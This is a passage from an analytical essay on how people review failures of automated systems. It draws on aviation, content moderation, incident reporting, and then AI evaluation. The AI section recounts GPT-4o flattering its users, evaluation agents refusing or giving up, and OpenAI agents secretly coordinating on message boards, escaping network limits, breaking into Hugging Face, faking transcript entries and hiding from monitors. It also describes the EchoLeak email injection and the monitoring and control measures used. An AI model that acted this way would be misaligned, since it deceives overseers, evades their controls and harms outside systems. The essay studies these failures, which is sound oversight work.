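Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have, and they may lose some skills while keeping others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this by removing automation in stages while 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Inside Science describes the stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director, a computer that shows where to point the aircraft. Without the flight director, they had to work out the direction from their instruments. Finally, with everything off, they had to remember where they were and where they should be going.

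The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it, and called this "flat-out intellectual work".

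Casner and colleagues also concluded that some pilots may have kept these skills better than others because they supervised the automation more actively. If so, pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer flies may stay in better practice than those whose minds wander. The experiment could not prove this, because pilots who were less able to begin with might also be more likely to let their minds wander.

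"Fading" is partly an inference too. The researchers did not test the same pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so some of the cognitive tasks may have been harder than the manual ones. The evidence on manual skills also conflicts. In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his colleagues cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation does weaken those skills.

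Still, the distinction between controlling the aircraft and keeping track of the flight is useful for thinking about red teams. Staff could probably resume routine work, such as recognising a refusal or running a familiar attack, after a long break. Knowing which weaknesses the last update left open, and what to try next, requires an understanding of the model that someone has to keep up to date. If red teamers are like Casner's pilots, they could easily pass a labelling test and yet have lost much of their ability to predict failures. A developer that tested its staff only by asking them to label transcripts would then be falsely reassured.

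Aviation also shows that results can improve while people lose skill. Flying became much safer over the decades when airlines automated their cockpits, although better engines, radar and training also contributed. An airline could accept some loss of navigation skill in exchange for fewer accidents overall, but it would still want its pilots to practise, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

### Meta's moderators

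Content moderation is the closest of the three fields to judging a model's output, since moderators read text and decide whether it breaks a written policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now replacing much of that reading with language models. In March 2026 it announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The AI could take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, so moderators would see less of it.

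By June the Financial Times was reporting a faster schedule. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review of some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Some headlines misapply that figure to all moderation. Four people familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that language models had already taken over about half of human review requests, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. The change could save the company billions of dollars a year.

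In November, Meta employees complained to the Guardian about the results, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should leave up. They also said that users find it harder to get such mistakes corrected and that "skeleton teams" run what remains of human moderation. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed.

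Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than people when acting against violating content, and found 10% more violations.

The size of that improvement depends on how good the moderators were. Suppose they removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly and 100 by mistake. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. If there were 1,800 violating posts, recall would rise from 50% to 55%. These gains are worthwhile but modest, and the AI would still miss almost half of the violations.

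The employees could be right as well. Suppose, as a invented example, that 80 of the moderators' 100 mistakes concerned posts in English and 20 concerned posts in other languages. If the AI cut the English mistakes to 56 but raised the others to 31, the total would be 87, or 13% fewer. Meta could truthfully report an improvement while users who write in other languages suffered over 50% more wrongful removals. Meta says that its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they could still moderate some of those languages poorly. A breakdown of the 13% by language would show whether the employees are describing a general problem or a few bad cases.

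Insider accounts and company figures are evidence of different things. An employee who looked for a team and found it gone can reliably report that, and can explain how its absence left a problem unsolved. But the employee cannot know how many mistakes Meta makes across billions of posts, and may be angry about colleagues who lost their jobs. Meta can count far more decisions than any employee sees, but it chooses what to count and has billions of dollars in savings to defend. Its figures also measure only output quality. The account of the missing teams is more relevant to institutional understanding, because a company cannot act on what it knows about a failure if nobody is left to do so.

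Some of Meta's early results also suggest that having fewer human readers need not mean more unnoticed failures. The company says its AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In another case, the AI detected an account takeover by combining three signals that would each have looked normal to a human reviewer on their own: a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile.

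TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk while moving work to other European offices and to AI. It said that automated systems already handled more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure how many of the removals were right, or what the remaining moderators can still do without the machines.

Social media companies have an advantage over AI developers in finding their mistakes because their users complain. People can appeal when their posts disappear and report abuse when they see it, but nobody appeals when a judge mislabels a response in a red-team test. Complaints are only useful if they reach someone, though. If a company estimated its error rate from successful appeals, making appeals harder would lower the estimate even if moderation hadn't improved.

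Meta's AI also depends on the people it is replacing. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that the company first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. With fewer moderators, Meta will have fewer new decisions for training and testing the model. Meta says that the AI adapts quickly to new slang and code words, and Alloula and colleagues found that automated judges made good use of new slang once someone had explained it. At Meta, the people most likely to notice that a harmless word had become an insult in Amharic or Tagalog were the moderators who read posts in those languages all day.

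## How aviation, hospitals and software teams review incidents

A moderator who notices a new insult can help only by telling someone who can change the rules. Aviation, hospitals and software companies all have systems for passing on such warnings. Someone who sees something go wrong writes an account, and other people decide how closely to read it, what to record and whom to tell.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

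In October 1974 an incident at United Airlines foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but the warning stayed inside United. In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect such warnings from the whole industry. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures up to December 2023, explains that pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily and in confidence. They also have an incentive to report, because the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the person writes to NASA within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

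Two analysts screen every report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort each report into broad categories, decide how to process it, and look for hazards that someone should hear about quickly. NASA also groups reports of the same event.

The analysts then pick some reports for detailed analysis. They code these using a standard list of categories and may phone the reporter if something is unclear. They remove identifying details, and after a final check the record enters a public database, with the reporter's narrative beside the analysts' codes. NASA sends the top strip of the form back to the reporter as proof of submission and destroys the original report to protect confidentiality.

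NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, compared with about 400 a month in its early days. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the database, which at the 2023 volume would be at most about 21,000. The Flight Safety Foundation, describing the system in about 2011, said that ASRS keeps some coded data from every report but the narrative only for those its analysts select. If that is still true, ASRS discards more than four fifths of the narratives after screening.

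The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has experts look at every report once and then discards most of the text, so nobody can return to a report that seemed ordinary at the time but turned out to be the first of its kind. AI developers can store almost every transcript, but people read very few of them. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for break-ins in July 2026 only because it had kept them.

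When analysts spot a hazard, they send a warning with identifying details removed to an organisation that can address it. A 2023 notice concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Urgent hazards go out as "Alert Bulletins", and analysts can also raise a problem in a monthly call with the FAA and others. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard and, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, does not verify the reports, so whoever receives a warning has to investigate it.

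NASA has issued fewer alerts per report since 2014. Its counts by subject add up to 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023, about one for every 600 reports. Subtracting these from the programme's totals gives about one for every 190 reports before 2014. Analysts with more to read might be missing hazards, but the rate would also have fallen if flying had become safer or if more reports described hazards NASA already knew about.

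People who file incident reports can also read each other's accounts. Since 1979, NASA has published *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter built around excerpts from the reports. It had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. Pilots who read it see a few original accounts that an expert thought were worth reading. An AI developer could circulate transcripts in the same way.

### Hospitals collected reports faster than they could use them

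Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly to imitate aviation. In 2016 the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health care had learned little because it collected many reports and investigated few. *Patient safety's missing link* (Hibbert, Healey and colleagues, 2016) similarly criticizes health care for concentrating on reporting incidents rather than responding to them. *Learning from incidents in healthcare*, also from 2016, describes local and national systems overwhelmed by the volume of reports. Its published summary recommends concentrating on what each provider can learn locally.

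When there are many reports, managers are also tempted to treat their number as a measure of safety. If reports of missing equipment fall by half, the hospital may have bought more equipment, or nurses may have given up reporting shortages. AI developers have less of this problem in their own tests, because they know how many attacks they ran.

Some researchers think large collections of reports can be useful. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, describes a method for learning from them. The group behind it had analysed over 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales, and agreed that simply gathering more reports was not the answer. Hibbert and colleagues also saw a use for large collections, provided that clinical experts read the reports and respond. This seems sensible for rare hazards, since a single hospital might see a particular equipment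 fault once and dismiss it as bad luck.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether experts should investigate a few events thoroughly on the spot or read many short accounts from across the country. An AI developer faces a similar choice between spending a week on one agent's transcript and spending it on several thousand short red-team attacks.

### Software postmortems, and models that write them

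After an outage, a software team writes a postmortem to explain what failed, why, and what the company will change. Many companies took the practice from Google, whose guidance recommends "blameless" postmortems, which look for weaknesses in the system rather than a culprit. Google's *Postmortem Culture* shows a badly written postmortem alongside the one its engineers actually wrote.

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, the responsible team reviews each incident with neighbouring teams and others affected. The incident stays open until engineering leaders, up to vice-president level for serious cases, agree that the preventive work has progressed far enough. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that the company had accumulated thousands of written reviews, but nobody could say why its databases kept failing. A careful reader gets through about four reviews an hour,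 so reading a thousand would take more than six working weeks.

Zalando had language models summarise the postmortems, sort them by database product, cut each to a digest of at most five sentences, and list the recurring patterns on one page. This cut the analysis from days to hours. The patterns included repeated mistakes in configuring Amazon's S3 storage service, and the company built automatic checks that Kolesnikov credits with preventing a quarter of later database incidents. Zalando did not compare the results with what a few engineers might have found by reading a hundred randomly chosen postmortems.

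The models' mistakes changed as the models improved. Small early models made things up in as many as 40% of cases. One invented an incident involving Amazon's DynamoDB database because the name appeared in the title of a linked document. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely made things up, but in about 10% of cases it still attributed the incident to a product that the postmortem had only mentioned. Staff compared every digest with the original at first, and later checked only a random 10% to 20%.

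People still edit the final report, because the models may overlook unfamiliar kinds of failure and their analysis of Zalando's in-house technology was unacceptably poor. But an editor who works only from digests cannot restore what the first summary omitted. Zalando told the model that writes this summary to remove speculation and tangential remarks, so it could leave out an engineer's tentative suspicion even when that is the only clue to a new cause.

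Zalando's engineers still investigated each outage and wrote it up before any model read about it, but other companies are automating the writing too. Bitpanda's *How AI is Revolutionizing Our Incident Response* introduces a bot that automates this work, which used to require staff to spend up to an hour collecting messages, logs and financial figures. *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem* describes a similar feature that the monitoring company Datadog offers its customers as a preview.

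The blog post *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026) objects to having a model write incident reports, but not to having it collect the material for them. People often discover that they do not understand an outage only when they try to explain it. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to check whether it fits the evidence, and it may include a nonexistent connection between two systems. Wrong code tends to fail a test, and a wrong diagnosis during an outage leaves the service down, but errors in a postmortem can go unnoticed after it is filed.

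This argument isn't backed by data, and an engineer who carefully corrects a draft might learn as much as one who writes from scratch. But the experiments on people who checked a machine's suggestions give some reason to doubt that they would learn as much, since many of the participants accepted wrong suggestions.

The closest measurement comes from radiotherapy. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the descriptions of 19 published incidents and asked for the root causes. Medical physicists compared the answers with an expert panel's analyses. On average, the models found 69% to 80% of the panel's causes. The physicists judged 77% to 92% of the causes the models listed to be correct, including some the panel had left out. The models added unsupported details in 11% to 61% of cases, though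 these were generally minor and rarely affected the recommended action.

One case described a routine alert during treatment, and nothing had gone wrong. Three models produced a root cause analysis anyway. The fourth declined, and the physicists agreed with it, but it failed every measure in the evaluation.

Even the good results are weak evidence that the models could investigate an incident, because they started from a finished description that may already have hinted at the causes. Wang and colleagues point out that a real analysis involves looking at the workplace, going through system logs and consulting other specialists. An AI agent with access to the logs could now do some of that, but it would not learn what the staff had never written down unless it asked them.

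### Details that codes and summaries drop

A Texas police officer who attends a crash fills in a form and writes a short narrative. The form has boxes only for what its designers thought to ask. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) lists things that officers write in the narrative and the boxes may miss, such as a driver having a seizure or falling asleep, a wheel coming off, or another motorist giving chase.

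Rafe and Das coded 195,857 of these narratives with Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers and writes no text. Compared with human readings of the same narratives, Jev reached an F1 score of 0.908, and one leading language model scored 0.059 higher. Adding Jev's answers to the boxes raised the number of injury and fatal crashes attributed to nine factors by 10,747 a year. Some of that increase could be false. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) warns that for certain factors, a count that people have not confirmed would be several times larger than what the narratives really add.

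A model can therefore recover a great deal that a form leaves out, and Rafe and Das put the cost at $774 for all five million narratives. But a person wrote the 27 questions it answered, and someone had to know that wheels come off before the model could count how often that happens.

Narratives also leave things out. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six models the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared the models' codes with the official ones in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*.

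| Detail | Best model's agreement with the official code | Agreement from always choosing the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Type of collision | 78.8% | 54.5% |
| Type of intersection | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Roadworks | 9.2% | 97.9% |
| Road surface | 1.4% | 83.9% |
| Light | 0.6% | 55.3% |

All six models answered "unknown" about the light for nearly every crash, rather than guessing wrong. When a model did give a code, for any of the six details, it agreed with the official record 88% to 95% of the time. The narratives averaged 35 words, and an officer who has already ticked "dark" probably sees no need to write it again, although the study cannot confirm this explanation. After Bharati and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, a simple keyword search did about as well as the best model.

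This is a reason for AI developers to keep the settings, the model version and the state of the computer with the transcript, which may not record any of them.

A summary can be more useful than the original. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, trained classifiers to predict the main problem that ASRS analysts had assigned to each report. Some did better with the analyst's synopsis (median length 19 tokens) than with the reporter's narrative (median 178). However, the same analyst writes the synopsis and assigns the problem, so the synopsis may just restate the answer. In aircraft repairs, where the answer came independently from records of replaced parts, classifiers did far better with the technician's report than with the customer's complaint. The technician had opened the unit and learned something the customer did not know. A summary written after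 an investigation can hold information that the raw record lacks, but an automated judge usually summarizes a transcript without investigating further.

Causes are harder to code than events. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, a reasoning model agreed with experts on whether a report described a medication error in 192 of 200 cases. In two of the eight disagreements, the model had followed its instructions literally and overlooked organisational or communication problems that the pharmacists considered relevant. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) tested models on a broader task, assigning codes from a scheme that covers everything from pilots' slips to failings in supervision and management. The best model matched the reference codes exactly in only 19% of cases and at least partly in 88%. A developer's dashboard that relied on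 codes like these could be roughly right about most failures while often getting part of the explanation wrong.

### What investigators of AI incidents need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods of accident investigation to AI. In its framework, causes can lie in how the developer built the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's own errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding a message. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a complete log of each component's inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning. The investigator also needs to know what the developer had recently changed and what each tool did.

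Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public notices describe the attack but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognized it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. These failures need different repairs, but a code such as "data leak caused by malicious email" would fit both. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, though Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

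Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of this material, because they draw on news stories and voluntary submissions. Developers have it, but they don't keep it forever. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but they also mean that records of a kind of failure nobody has thought to detect are likely to be deleted within a month. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do risky work, such as handling money, even if nobody has reported a problem.

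If investigators of an AI incident have the same model version, inputs and tools, they can rerun it, changing one thing at a time to see whether the failure still occurs. This is a great advantage over NASA's analysts, who can only telephone a pilot and ask what happened.

### Why it is hard to say what works

It seems important to have expert readers, preserved accounts, someone with the authority to act and some reply to the people who report, but no system here isolates the effect of any of these. ASRS has expert readers and a popular newsletter, and keeps perhaps a fifth of its narratives. It has no authority, so it relies on airports and regulators to act, and they usually have a strong interest in doing so. Zalando requires a manager to sign off each review. Critics of hospital reporting mainly complain that nobody has the time to read reports and respond.

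The case for authority is the easiest to make, because a warning prevents nothing unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Meta's employees described having this problem when they looked for teams that no longer existed. The case for expert readers is less certain. Flying became safer while ASRS operated, but there were other reasons for that, and NASA chose the success stories in its own briefing. The Los Angeles airport might have repainted its X even without the notice.

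NASA could find out how much its analysts contribute by having a language model screen the same reports and comparing the hazards each identifies. It would have to use new reports because it has destroyed the old originals, including any whose importance its analysts missed.

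## Cases from AI developers and evaluators

AI developers and the organisations that test their models have described a few failures in enough detail to compare what the scores suggested, what people noticed and what anyone did in response. The failures range from a chatbot that flattered its users to a break-in at another company.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

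The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. Experienced staff also talked to each new model before launch, in sessions they called "vibe checks". None of them explicitly raised sycophancy, but some worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

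OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a vague feeling about it. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call", and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had convinced the company that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this failure. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then used the same kind of ratings to judge the update. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether people are pleased, so the good result may have partly reflected the sycophancy itself. Testing more users would have reduced random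 error but not this bias.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some people at the company understood the risk and others noticed something odd, but apparently nothing in the launch process connected the two.

The testers' reaction resembles the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, since they noticed something they could not name. But it is hard to say how much weight such a hunch deserves, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they doubted every second update, being right once would be weak evidence that their hunches are reliable.

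OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That commitment gives testers more authority, which would probably have helped more in April than extra hours of testing.

### Refusals hidden in a pass rate

A pass rate, the share of attempts in which an agent completes its task, can hide several kinds of failure. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an early study of agents built on nine models. The agents attempted 71 hacking exercises and produced 6,390 transcripts, which works out to ten attempts per model on each exercise.

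One agent refused to do the exercise in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30% of its attempts. Several gave up easily on difficult exercises, and about 30% of their messages said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided". Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. All of these look the same in a pass rate as an agent that tried hard but lacked the skill.

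The difference matters for safety because a low pass rate on hacking exercises is reassuring only if the agent cannot do them. If a provider's filter stops 30% of an agent's attempts and the agent solves 40% of all attempts, it has solved 57% of the attempts the filter didn't stop. A criminal who got around the filter might succeed closer to 57% of the time, depending on whether the filter mostly stopped easy or difficult attempts.

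Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel, and the institute studied them by measuring features such as the length and type of the agents' messages. It recommends that other evaluators review transcripts in "a systematic and quantitative way". This case is therefore a good argument for keeping and analysing transcripts, but a weaker one for having people read them in full, since a model could count the refusals.

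### A nine-point gain that mostly disappeared

Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested a new model on data analysis and found that it beat its predecessor by nine points. The result looked worth sending to the company's researchers. Buleandra read the transcripts first and saw that the new model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. The clause happened to avoid a bug in the harness, the software that runs the test. After Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared.

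This account comes from Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a write-up of a talk Buleandra gave at an Arize event. Arize sells software for inspecting agents' transcripts, so it stands to gain if readers accept the account's conclusion. The write-up doesn't give the number of points left after the repair.

Anthropic gives similar advice in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which says that the company does not take scores at face value until someone "reads some transcripts". In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that chance made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model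 in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. The example does not show how much of the increase came from the bug fixes alone.

The guide also describes a mistake in a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Some tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction lost marks, so anyone who ranked models by these scores would have unknowingly favored those that ignored it.

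Test errors can evidently make a model look better or worse than it is. Staff are more likely to investigate a surprising score, such as a sudden gain or a strong model's poor result. If an error produces roughly the expected score, nobody has an obvious reason to read the transcripts. A developer could reduce this problem by reading a few transcripts from every test, however ordinary the result. Anthropic's guide suggests reading a sample every week.

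The guide lists manual review as a way to build intuition about how models fail and to catch subtle problems, but says that it is slow, does not scale, covers material unevenly and suffers when reviewers get tired. It also says that occasional human review is enough once a system of model-based graders is robust. But people found the bugs in these examples by looking closely at tests that appeared to work, so a developer could easily decide too early that its system is robust.

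### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

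The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages that they could all reach. The notes grew into a message board. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what its staff and security tools detected from then on.

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
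| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the package store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
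| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the store's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

By the end of their investigation on 27 June, the responders knew that agents which were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages and using the package store to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may not have found the hacking alarming because the run was a hacking test.

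When the package store failed a week later, the responders' knowledge had not reached the leaders in charge of the response, who were unaware of the message board and of how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Rebuilding the store had erased the message board, but only as a side effect, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

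OpenAI as an organization therefore did not understand the failure, even though some of its staff had seen it directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in, because the model most responsible for it had trained while the first message board was active. But stopping the run would have given someone a good reason to read the board, where agents were already sharing ways around the network restrictions.

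### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already used models to check the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. These monitors might have raised the alarm, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

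The monitors OpenAI had in July might have done worse, because during the investigation the company improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether staff would have taken the alert seriously.

OpenAI also checked whether the safeguards it uses for customers would have caught the agents. Its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged their work as unsafe. This is not very informative, since ExploitGym's tasks require hacking and the filters would presumably flag an honest attempt too. A better test used "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. Giving the models the same instructions and software as in ChatGPT could also make them more than 100 times less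 likely to attack systems outside their task.

The incident supports both sides of the argument about automation. People saw the message board at least twice before the break-in and did not stop the agents, so seeing a failure directly was not enough. Security tools raised the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and wider monitoring might have raised one sooner. But the June alarm worked and people decided the run could continue, so a better monitor might only have given them another alert to misjudge.

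OpenAI's new rules take away some of that discretion. When responders get one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the responders confirmed the activity, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run if the system had rated the alert severe enough.

OpenAI also went back over one of the training runs behind the model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Staff who watched only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

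ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Anthropic warns in its guide that when capable models always fail a task, the task is usually broken. If someone at OpenAI had read a few of the failed attempts at these tasks, they might have noticed earlier that agents with impossible tasks were looking for ways to cheat.

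### How outside researchers studied 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files during six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

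The researchers gave most of this work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them, and picked out notable examples. The researchers then read many of the messages and some passages from the transcripts. The analysis agents had found most of these passages, but the researchers chose some at random and OpenAI's staff recommended others.

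This combination produced results that three people could not have reached by reading alone. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice this for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were studying. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to check the case, and it suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other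 agents on the message board had approved the plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

The analysis also shows how a search can miss a failure that nobody has described. Some agents faked parts of their own transcripts, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. An early search for deception missed this. The researchers discovered it through follow-up work on their third visit and added a search for tampering, which led them to 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. That search still missed some, including faked commands by the agent that had started the message board. The fakes the researchers saw were small experiments, but they mean that even someone who reads a complete transcript may not learn what an agent did.

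Studying the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answer but thought the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it properly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, as the company explains, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them. METR's evidence on motives is tentative, though. Analysis agents judged that about 60% of 100 agents that joined at the peak were mainly interested in the scorer, and the researchers did not have time to check those judgements carefully.

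METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents.

### Which cases become public

The outside researchers' findings depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. When OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample, it found the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which the researchers already had. With these, they could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

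OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they investigate (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

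Nolan's article describes a similar incident at OpenAI. For about two months in 2026, the company's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits and sharing tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. American law did not require the company to disclose the incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

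Published cases are a selected sample, because companies can keep embarrassing failures to themselves and engineers are more likely to give a talk about a time when reading transcripts overturned a result than about the many times it changed nothing. The cases show that scores can mislead and that people who read transcripts sometimes notice, but not how often either happens.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

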